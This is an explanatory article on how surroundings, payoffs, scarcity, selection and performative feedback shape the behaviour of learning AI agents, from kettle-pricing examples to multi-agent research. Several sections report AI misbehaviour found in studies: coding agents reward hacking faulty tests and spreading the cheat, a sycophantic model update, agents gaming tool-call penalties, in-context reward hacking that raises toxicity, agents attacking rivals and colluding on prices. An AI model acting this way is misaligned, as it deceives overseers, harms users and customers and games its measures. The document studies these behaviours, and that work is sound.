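# How the deployment environment and system structure shape the behaviour of learning AI agents

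## What does it mean for surroundings to shape a learning agent?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal or reward. Its behaviour depends partly on how its developers built and trained it, and partly on its surroundings: what earns a reward there, which other agents it meets, what it can see and who can overrule it. The same agent can therefore behave differently in different surroundings, and if it learns, what it learns in one setting can affect how it behaves in the next.

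Psychologists have long argued over how much of a person's conduct comes from disposition, meaning stable traits, and how much from the situation. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying AI systems the way ethologists study animals, by observing what they do in particular settings. They argued that studying source code is not enough, because companies often keep it secret and even published code may predict little about a system that interacts with others. Following the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, they proposed asking what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual acquired it, what function keeps it in use, and how it evolved. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), later sorted the influences on language-model agents into intrinsic attributes, constraints from the environment, and feedback from the agent's own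 interactions. Feedback makes disposition and situation hard to separate in a learning agent, because the situations it encounters can change its later dispositions.

### A pricing agent

An online kettle shop might let an agent set its price each morning. The agent observes the shop's stock, yesterday's sales and perhaps a rival's price. Its action is today's price and its reward is the day's profit. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into a price. This can be a readable rule, such as "charge £20 unless more than fifty kettles are in stock", or a neural network that nobody can read. The deployment environment is everything outside the agent that it meets in use, including customers, rival shops, the sales database and the owner's rules.

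Such an agent might learn by reinforcement, trying prices and shifting towards those that earned more. Or it might be a large language model inside software that runs a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning, acting and observing the outcome, then repeating. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy of a language-model agent as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. The weights are the parameters that training sets, and the context is the text the model reads during a task, including its instructions. Experience can change the weights or the context. It can also change which agents remain in use, without changing the weights or context of any agent.

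### Three routes from surroundings to behaviour

Suppose first that the shop retrains its agent on each day's sales. This is a weight update, and its speed depends on the systems around the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code-editor company Cursor, describes turning users' reactions to a coding model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting edits, Cursor reported that rolling out a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

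A weight update persists across tasks, even after a conversation is deleted, so to remove it developers must restore older weights or train again. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. OpenAI first edited the model's standing instructions, which quickly softened the behaviour, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. Cursor's engineers instead used further training to correct their model, Composer. They had been discarding training examples with broken tool calls, so Composer was not penalised for them, and it began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers started counting broken calls as failures and continued training.

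In-context adaptation needs no training. If the pricing agent reads a note that kettles sold badly at £22, the note can affect the next price it sets. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. Placing records of earlier attempts in the context, with the weights frozen, raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. The result comes from one fairly small model. However, agents with old records in their context often skipped inspecting and checking the current task.

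How long the change lasts depends on where the text is stored. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, distinguish the context window, which lasts for one session, from an external store of notes, which persists across sessions. In both cases the weights don't change (θ_t = θ_0), so removing the text also removes the behaviour acquired from it. Notes can also pass on less of a behaviour than the original conversation does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden shortcut could pass. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was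 39%.

However, a change in behaviour can persist in a group even when its members have no memory. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated 50 copies of one model choosing between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read the others' current opinions and stated its own, with no memory of earlier steps. On one topic, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their answer, waited for the majority to switch, and then removed the added agents. The majority kept its new opinion because each agent read the majority view, adopted it, and so became part of what the next agent read. Undoing an in-context change in a group may therefore require resetting many agents at once.

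The third route is selection. A chain with twenty shops might run twenty versions of the pricing agent, drop the least profitable and copy the best. Average behaviour across the chain would then change even though no version had learned anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Twenty agents with identical weights and different instructions answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced the instructions of agents that went bankrupt. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token (a fragment of text the model produces), accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the agents that wrote least survived and writing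 less made their calculations less accurate.

Selection can be slow because it only spreads variants that already exist. If a better variant grows 10% faster per generation than the rest, it needs about 31 generations to go from one in twenty to half the population, and about 145 if it starts at one in a million. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when good variants begin rare, while the time needed by agents that learn and pass on what they learned does not depend on that initial rarity. Actual timescales are harder to state. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who tend to copy better-performing assistants and prompts, and it describes where the copying settles but not how long that takes.

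The effect of selection lasts as long as the mix of agents does. An owner can reverse it by restoring discarded versions. The owner can also change the conditions for survival and wait, but this works only if some useful variety remains or new variants keep arriving. In eight of Pilgrim and colleagues' ten runs with the token charge, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single founder.

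### The parts of system structure

System structure means who interacts with whom, what each can see, what each gains or loses, and who can approve, reward or punish. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for language-model agents that also includes the order of turns, what agents keep in memory and which tools they have. Six parts are enough to describe the pricing example: payoffs, information, links, the number and kind of agents, authority, and the timing of feedback.

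In an invented example, two shops buy kettles at £10 each and sell them for either £20 or £16. A hundred customers arrive each day. If the shops charge the same price, each gets fifty customers; otherwise, the cheaper shop gets ninety. Their daily profits are as follows.

| | Rival charges £20 | Rival charges £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges £20 | Shop £500, rival £500 | Shop £100, rival £540 |
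| Shop charges £16 | Shop £540, rival £100 | Shop £300, rival £300 |

A shop earns more that day by charging £16, whatever its rival does. Both shops charging £16 is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. It is also the outcome of a social dilemma, because each shop gains by cutting its price but both end up with £300 when they could have had £500. Only the shops lose, since customers pay less. The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that learning agents will reach it, and researchers have found language-model agents that divide markets between them without being told to collude.

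If the marketplace charges £50 a day for any listing below £20, a shop that undercuts a £20 rival earns £490, less than the £500 it would earn by holding its price. Both shops charging £20 is now an equilibrium. Both charging £16 is still one, because a shop that raises its price alone drops from £250 to £100. The shops' starting prices may determine which equilibrium they reach. A fee above £200 would leave only the £20 equilibrium.

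The information an agent receives limits which policies it can follow. A shop can follow the rule "charge what the rival charged yesterday" only if it can see yesterday's price. Against a rival that follows this rule, a shop that cuts its price earns £40 more on the first day and £200 less on every day after. A shop that cannot see its rival's price cannot follow the rule, although if its demand is usually steady, it might infer a cut from a day with only ten customers.

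Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, whether or not they exchange messages. The industry representatives they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different staff could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. In the kettle trade, the shops are linked by the customers they share. If each shop instead had fifty customers of its own who would buy at either price, the dilemma would disappear, because each shop would make £500 profit by charging £20 and only £300 by charging £16.

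With ten shops instead of two, each earns £100 when all charge £20, while one shop that undercuts the rest and still draws ninety customers earns £540. The gain from undercutting is therefore £440, up from £40 with two shops. The kind of rival also matters. In the two-shop case, if the rival's owner reviews prices once a month, the undercutter can earn the extra £40 a day for thirty days.

Those with authority over an agent can remove some of its possible actions. If both owners forbid prices below £18, both agents charge £20, but if only one does, its agent earns £100 a day while the rival earns £540. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to who can impose a rule on everyone: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept a shared framework, or agents interact in an open environment with no central authority.

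The timing of feedback limits which effects a reward can include. Customers who resent a high price may stay away next month, but a reward computed each evening won't include those lost sales. An agent that updates its weights nightly will train on that incomplete reward. One that adapts in context can respond to the later loss only if somebody adds it to what the agent reads. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, and they expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer signals.

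### Why a test of one agent may not carry over to a group

If a tester pairs the pricing agent with a simulated rival that always charges £20, the agent undercuts the rival and the tester records an aggressive price-cutter. That result is accurate for a rival with a fixed price, but the same learning procedure may settle on holding the price when the rival matches every cut.

In a group, one agent's output becomes another's input, so each agent meets situations that did not arise when it was tested alone. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use the term emergent behaviour for what arises through interaction and cannot be deduced from the individual components. The difference between group and individual behaviour can be unwelcome. Across 12 business and software tasks, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, as their title states, *AI Organizations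 can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

The model still matters. When De Marzo and colleagues gave the same pair of opinions to a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, groups that began with a large majority against the model's own leaning did not keep that majority. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Testing an agent alone measures something real, but it cannot show how much the result will change when the agent is in a group.

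### Separating the surroundings from the model

Rahwan and colleagues distinguish between comparing different machines under the same conditions and comparing one machine across different conditions. The second comparison isolates the effect of the surroundings if the machine's weights and instructions stay the same and only one feature of the surroundings changes.

That condition is easy to break. Vaid found that agents with unchanged weights cheated far more in teams once they could see a cheat that had been accepted, but an earlier gap had a different cause. In the first round, before any teammate's work had appeared, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The team instructions contained one extra sentence, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68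 team agents did. The wording had caused a difference that looked like an effect of working in a team. In later experiments, Vaid showed agents an identical cheat and varied only its label, which is a much cleaner test of the effect of approval.

Selection experiments need a further control, because copying with variation can shift behaviour even when nothing favours one variant over another. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy still drifted from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that drift was not statistically significant, but it was about half the size of the rise in the market that fined errors, so selection may not have caused the whole rise. The fall to 10% in the other market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the drift. As the researchers acknowledge, the two markets differed in fines and token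 charges, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two rules.

Agents that update their weights can have the same weights only at the start, since each environment then trains a different policy. The experimenter has to begin with identical copies, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and then compare the trained agents in a common setting. Differences in behaviour that persist there are stored in the weights, while differences that disappear were responses to the agents' immediate surroundings.

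## How do payoffs and scarcity change what agents learn to do to one another?

A learner can rely on its past results when it is the only learner in a stable environment. If the kettle shop's rival always charges £20, the profits that the shop's agent records this month are still good evidence next month, but they may not be if the rival is also learning. A price of £16 that earned £540 a day earns £300 once the rival has cut its price too, even though the customers and the marketplace are the same. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* how one player experiences the other's learning as an environment that keeps changing. Each agent's response then changes the environment in which the other is learning. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*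 that developers still train language-model agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the surroundings.

Several agents learning at once may still settle. If one action is best whatever the others do, as undercutting is in the kettle example without a fee, the others' changing behaviour makes little difference to where they end up. In other games, the agents keep adapting to one another. Suppose one agent earns a point when the two agents' choices match and the other earns a point when they differ. Whenever the first learns to match, the second gains by switching, and then the first gains by switching too. In a simple model of learning, the pair repeat this cycle forever and never reach the equilibrium, in which both choose at random. With more actions, the sequence of behaviour may never repeat.

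### How a fine changes what the same learner does

The replicator equation is a simple way to work out where such learning leads. It describes a large population in which an action spreads when it earns more than the average. Let x be the share of agents that cooperate, with the rest defecting. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperating − payoff of defecting)

The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. The factor x(1 − x) slows change when one action is rare and stops it when nobody uses that action, because there is nothing to copy. The equation is a mean-field model because it tracks shares rather than individual agents. Researchers have written related equations for groups of language models.

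In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player social dilemma, the agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A fine, f, on every defection would lower the defector's payoff by f.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff of defecting | 5 − f | 1 − f |

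The payoff from cooperating exceeds the payoff from defecting by f − 2 when the other agent cooperates and by f − 1 when it defects. An agent meets a cooperator with probability x, so the expected difference is x(f − 2) + (1 − x)(f − 1) = f − 1 − x.

The same learners end up behaving differently depending on the fine, f. With a fine below 1, the difference is always negative and everyone ends up defecting. With a fine above 2, it is always positive and everyone ends up cooperating. Between 1 and 2, the share of cooperators settles at f − 1. For example, with a fine of 1.5, the difference is −0.4 when 90% of agents cooperate, so cooperation declines. When only 10% cooperate, the difference is +0.4 and cooperation grows. Both populations end at 50% cooperation.

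A mixture arises because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a medium-sized fine deters defection only while defectors are common. For the kettle shops, undercutting gains more against a rival that cuts its price (£200) than against one that holds it (£40). With the £50 listing fee, and with shops from a large population meeting in pairs, the equation gives a tipping point. If more than about 94% of shops start by charging £20, all end up charging £20, and if fewer do, all end up charging £16. A medium-sized penalty can therefore produce a stable mixture in one market and an all-or-nothing result in another.

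The equation also approximates some individual learners. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) sets out the link for Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action pays, and moves it part of the way towards the latest payoff: new Q = (1 − α)Q + α × payoff, where α is the step size. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is its exploration rate. A low T means that it nearly always picks the action with the higher estimate. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, its probability of cooperating follows

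dx/dt = x(1 − x)[payoff difference − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The extra term pushes the agent towards trying both actions equally often, and it vanishes as T approaches zero. With no fine and T at 0.25, about 1.7% of choices are still cooperative when learning settles. According to *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023), this approximation accurately describes how learning agents behave.

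But *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction to the game theory of learning, warns against applying replicator results directly to learning agents, and the fine example shows why. With two agents, each with its own probability of cooperating, and a fine of 1.5, each agent does better by cooperating if the other mostly defects, and by defecting if the other mostly cooperates. When T is below 0.25, an even split, with both cooperating half the time, is unstable, and any small difference between them grows. At a T of 0.2, one settles at cooperating about 86% of the time and the other at about 14%. At 0.1, one cooperates more than 99% of the time and the other less than 1%. The average cooperation rate is still about a half, but at a T of 0.1 the agent that mostly defects earns close to 3.5 a round and the other close to nothing. The example also assumes that the fine follows every defection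 at once, and a late or uncertain fine has less effect.

### Scarcity and aggression

Most agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect through long sequences of moves, rather than choosing between two actions in a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues called this kind of game a sequential social dilemma. In it, cooperating and defecting are whole policies, and the payoffs between those policies form a social dilemma. The researchers trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action, in two small grid worlds.

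In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only benefit of firing is having the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removal lasted, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removals short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Scarcer apples and longer removals both increase the payoff from removing a rival.

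To check that these were social dilemmas, the researchers played policies from the peaceful and aggressive settings against one another and recorded the rewards. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents most inclined to aggression had no reason to learn to attack.

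In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a third (the prey). When one wolf catches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or widening the radius, produced more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

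Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard the behaviours are to learn, since aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more than hunting alone. The replicator equation cannot represent these differences because it treats both actions as available from the start. The result also counts against any general claim that more capable agents are more cooperative, or less.

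The networks were very small by current standards, and each game had only two learners. But the researchers kept the learning algorithm fixed while they changed the apples, the removals and the bonus, so the design still cleanly isolates the influence of the environment.

### Agents that set one another harder tasks

In Gathering, the experimenters changed the payoffs, but agents can also change what it takes to earn a payoff while the reward rule stays the same. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, and agents earned no reward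 for touching objects.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But by 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

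This is an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that competing learners create for one another. Through it, a simple, unchanging reward can lead to behaviour that nobody specified, including the use of flaws in the simulator. All three training runs followed the sequence, but fewer stages appeared when the layout had less random variation.

The skills were also less general than the sequence suggests. The researchers retrained the agents on five new tests, such as counting hidden boxes and building from a plan. Hide-and-seek training gave a modest advantage over both comparison methods on three of them. It was slightly worse than one alternative at counting, and slower than starting from scratch at building a shelter. The researchers did not expect further stages in this game, so the evidence supports a run of about six adaptations rather than endless escalation.

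### Populations that evolve without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed the reward. Their agents were small neural networks without memory, living on a grid. Each needed water, energy and a substance called biomass to survive, and an agent that gathered enough could copy itself with small random changes to its weights. No agent learned during its life, so the population could change only through selection on these random variations. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

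In one set of worlds, with sea on one side and a beach on the other, early agents wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on land, and the population in the water shrank for lack of it. Agents with a built-in compass evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. This happened in all 12 runs in the three largest sizes of world and in five of eight runs in the two smallest. Without a compass, it happened in one run out of 20. The agents' ability to perceive direction therefore mattered a great deal, as a shop's ability to see its rival's price does.

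World size also mattered, and not only because a larger world offers more opportunities for the behaviour to arise by chance. The researchers compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. The behaviour evolved in every large world, and none of those populations died out, whereas many of the small populations did. On a map of fixed size, varying the starting population from 128 to 8,192 made no clear difference, because the available resources soon brought every population to a similar size.

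Richer worlds supported larger populations, which found the new behaviour more reliably and died out less often. The researchers had switched off attacking in those tests, so the results show that scarcity hinders survival and innovation but give no evidence on whether it leads to aggression. In a separate test, agents could attack, and a kill released the victim's resources for others to eat. Halving the damage, so that one attack no longer killed, made attacks much rarer, and the population grew. Lowering the return on violence reduced it, as it had in Gathering, although here behaviour changed through selection rather than learning.

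### What language models do with a shared resource

Language models already have tendencies from training, and in most experiments on shared resources their weights stay fixed, so they can respond to scarcity only by adapting in context. The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but fishing ends if the stock falls below 5. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 40 tons and regrows to 80 in the first month, falls to 20 and regrows to 40 in the second, and runs out in the third.

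The researchers ran 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, in three such settings. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while most of the smaller models exhausted it within a month or two. Models that were better at working out the consequences of a catch also lasted longer. This resembles Wolfpack, where more capable agents more often managed the harder policy, whether that was restraint or coordination. Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. Reminding each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount raised survival by an average of four months.

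GovSim did not vary how fast the resource grew back, so it cannot test the effect of scarcity. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did vary this rate. Four copies of one model drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They were instructed to keep their own supply going and could not communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, and in the main comparison only the rate of renewal changed. When the reserve could renew by 11 kilowatt-hours or more a round, all three models tested kept it at or very near the level at which it renews fastest. When it could renew by at most 9.17, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The depletion was avoidable, because a computed plan in which all four agents followed the same rule preserved the reserve under the same conditions.

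As in Gathering, scarcity made outcomes worse, but the mechanism may differ. Agents that just kept meeting their needs would leave the reserve intact in the generous setting and drain it in the scarce one. The experiment shows that the models failed to cut back enough, not that scarcity made them greedier. They also had no way to attack one another. More reasoning effort helped only one of the three models, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, so the link between capability and restraint in GovSim does not fully carry over.

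In these two studies, the effect of patience depends on how agents earn the delayed reward. Leibo and colleagues found that agents which gave more weight to future rewards defected more in Gathering, where the delayed reward comes from getting rid of a rival. In the energy commons, it comes from leaving something in the reserve, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future.

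Direct evidence that scarcity makes language models hostile is weaker. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents with little energy side by side in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Describing the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. The test had no comparison condition with plentiful food. Every rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per model.

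*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents low on stock in a simulated market had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message, but the association weakened and lost statistical significance when other models judged the messages. *The Energy Society* (2026) reports that when the number of available jobs was halved, larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, while three small models stayed active throughout. In the cooperative setting, two of those three were more efficient than they had been with the full number of jobs.

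Training the weights of language models produces results much closer to the older work. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded only for its own score, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. They labelled the prisoner's dilemma actions A and B so that the models would not simply recall the game. The models tended to cooperate at first, but training lowered average rewards to the level of mutual greed in all three games.

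The researchers then added a term to the weight update that favours actions that help the other agent when the learner has recently done well, and discourages them when it has done badly. In effect, the learner rewards good treatment and punishes bad. Agents trained this way earned more together and still resisted exploitation. However, the training requires information about the other agent's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share.

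### What these worlds leave out

Each of these environments fixes in advance who takes part and what they can do. The replicator equation and the two grid games allow no promises or contracts. Hide-and-seek gives two teams exactly opposed rewards, so it cannot show whether rivals would learn to cooperate. The evolving agents have no memory, so they cannot retaliate against a particular neighbour that attacked them. In GovSim, every agent has the same role and the same right to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes this and proposes a version in which one agent may take everything that is left. The energy study leaves out negotiation and mixtures of different models.

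None of these simulations includes the agents' owners, who in deployment can rewrite the reward, replace the model or withdraw it from a bad arrangement. Most also leave out anyone outside the group who is harmed by what its members agree on. Cooperation in GovSim keeps fish in the lake for everyone. Two kettle shops that learn to hold their price at £20 are cooperating in the same technical sense, but their customers pay £4 more for every kettle, and that loss isn't part of either shop's reward.

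## What happens when agents learn from the reactions they provoke?

The agents in those simulations changed one another's rewards. A deployed agent can also change how the people it deals with behave, and therefore the data its developers use to train the next version. Suppose the kettle shop's agent forecasts strong sales and the owner responds by putting kettles on the front page. Kettles then sell well partly because of the forecast. If the owner trains the next version on those sales, that version learns from data the earlier forecast helped to produce.

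Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this feedback loop mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic can instead reduce traffic, since drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

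### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Each retraining picks the parameters that would have done best on the latest data:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model.

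In the simplest case, the model is a single number, such as an estimate of daily kettle sales. Suppose actual sales average 10 + e × the current estimate, where e measures how strongly the estimate affects sales. If the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the average of the latest data, so each retraining replaces the estimate with 10 + e × its current value.

With e = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the estimates run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20. Retraining leaves an estimate of 20 unchanged, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and halves any other estimate's distance from 20. With e = 1.2, the estimates run 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. Retraining would leave an estimate of −50 unchanged, but it multiplies any other estimate's distance from −50 by 1.2. A real shop would eventually run out of stock or customers, and sales would then stop following the formula.

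The general condition for convergence uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. The other two describe the loss: γ is the least it curves as the parameters change, and β is the most its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

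ε < γ/β

For squared error in the kettle example, γ and β are both 2, so the estimates converge whenever e lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, could retrain ten times in about two days. With e = 0.5, those ten rounds would remove 99.9% of the initial distance.

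Some feedback loops have no stable point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the estimate is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. The same pattern could arise if all drivers avoided whichever road was forecast to be busy.

A developer can dampen some of these swings by reusing old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges in a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier versions. In the kettle formula with e = −1.2, where a high estimate depresses sales, ordinary retraining makes the estimate swing more widely each time, but averaging the data from the last two versions makes the swings shrink. With e = 1.2, the same averaging only slows the growth.

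These results are a poor guide to large language models. *Performative Prediction* gives counterexamples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped, and neural networks generally break the assumption about curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that retraining may still converge in that case, but this is not guaranteed. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so it doesn't cover users who get bored, learn to distrust the model or stop using it.

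### How a learner can gain by changing its users

A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, half of a shop's visitors drink tea and half drink coffee. Without the model's influence, 70% of the tea drinkers and 30% of the coffee drinkers would buy a kettle. But the shop advertises more to visitors with high scores, so for every 10 points a score is above or below 50%, the real purchase rate rises or falls by 2 points.

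The stable model predicts 75% for tea drinkers and 25% for coffee drinkers, and both predictions come true. A model that predicts 83% and 17% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Its predictions are too extreme, because the real rates move only to about 77% and 23%, but the visitors also become easier to predict, which reduces the error more than the extreme predictions increase it. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, the predictions differ from 50% by μ/(1 − ε) in the stable model and by μ/(1 − 2ε) in the best-scoring one, where μ and ε are both 0.2.

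Ordinary retraining does not find the best-scoring model because it treats the latest data as given. A reinforcement learner might find it if its reward includes what happens after its predictions take effect. It would try more extreme scores, record lower errors and move further in that direction. It could do this without planning to influence anyone, or even representing the visitors as people it could influence. Causal diagrams can reveal this kind of incentive before training.

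The data can also change while the behaviour being predicted stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who altered details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, while their chance of default stayed the same. Both reactions change the training data, but the model changes the behaviour it is predicting only in the kettle example. That example proves that the incentive can exist, but these calculations don't show whether deployed agents act on it.

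### Feedback within one task

In-context adaptation can also form a feedback loop, when a model writes something, reads the reaction and tries again. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it improves the measured result at the expense of something the measure leaves out. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in an agent's helpfulness and a fall in its safety between its first step and a later one. For example, an agent told to delete a list of tasks might remove the protection from a task it was supposed to leave alone.

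Wan and colleagues had four models from 2024 or earlier rewrite tweets over several rounds to attract more engagement, with GPT-3.5 standing in for the readers. Toxicity tended to rise over the rounds in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5 as the writer, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. With no trend, the figure would be about 50%, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of a rise, although its average trend was statistically significant.

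In a competitive version, every agent saw the most engaging tweet from the previous round. Toxicity rose in 50% of GPT-3.5's runs and 69% of GPT-4's, both lower than when the models worked alone. Wan and colleagues argue that competition strongly reinforced the harm, but their figures don't show that it made the harm worse.

Obstacles had a clearer effect on GPT-3.5. In a simulated environment with software tools, it acted unsafely in 10% of tasks when the tools worked and in 32% when up to two errors could occur. With up to three errors, the rate fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. GPT-4's rate did not rise with errors.

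Models behaved unsafely less often when they wrote their own safety rules before starting and then chose among several candidate actions. For Llama-3.1-405B, the share of tasks with an unsafe action fell from 33% to 6%. In one test, a version of this method with three initial candidates used nearly five times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

The measured result may be wrong. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model edit college application essays and another judge them. They began with 23 essays, ran five rounds of editing under four conditions and had three people grade each version. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones.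 The problem therefore came from the exchange between writer and judge, not simply from using a model as the judge.

The two roles drifted away from human opinion when both saw the same number of earlier drafts. When one saw more drafts than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and the human scores for GPT-4 were rising again by the end.

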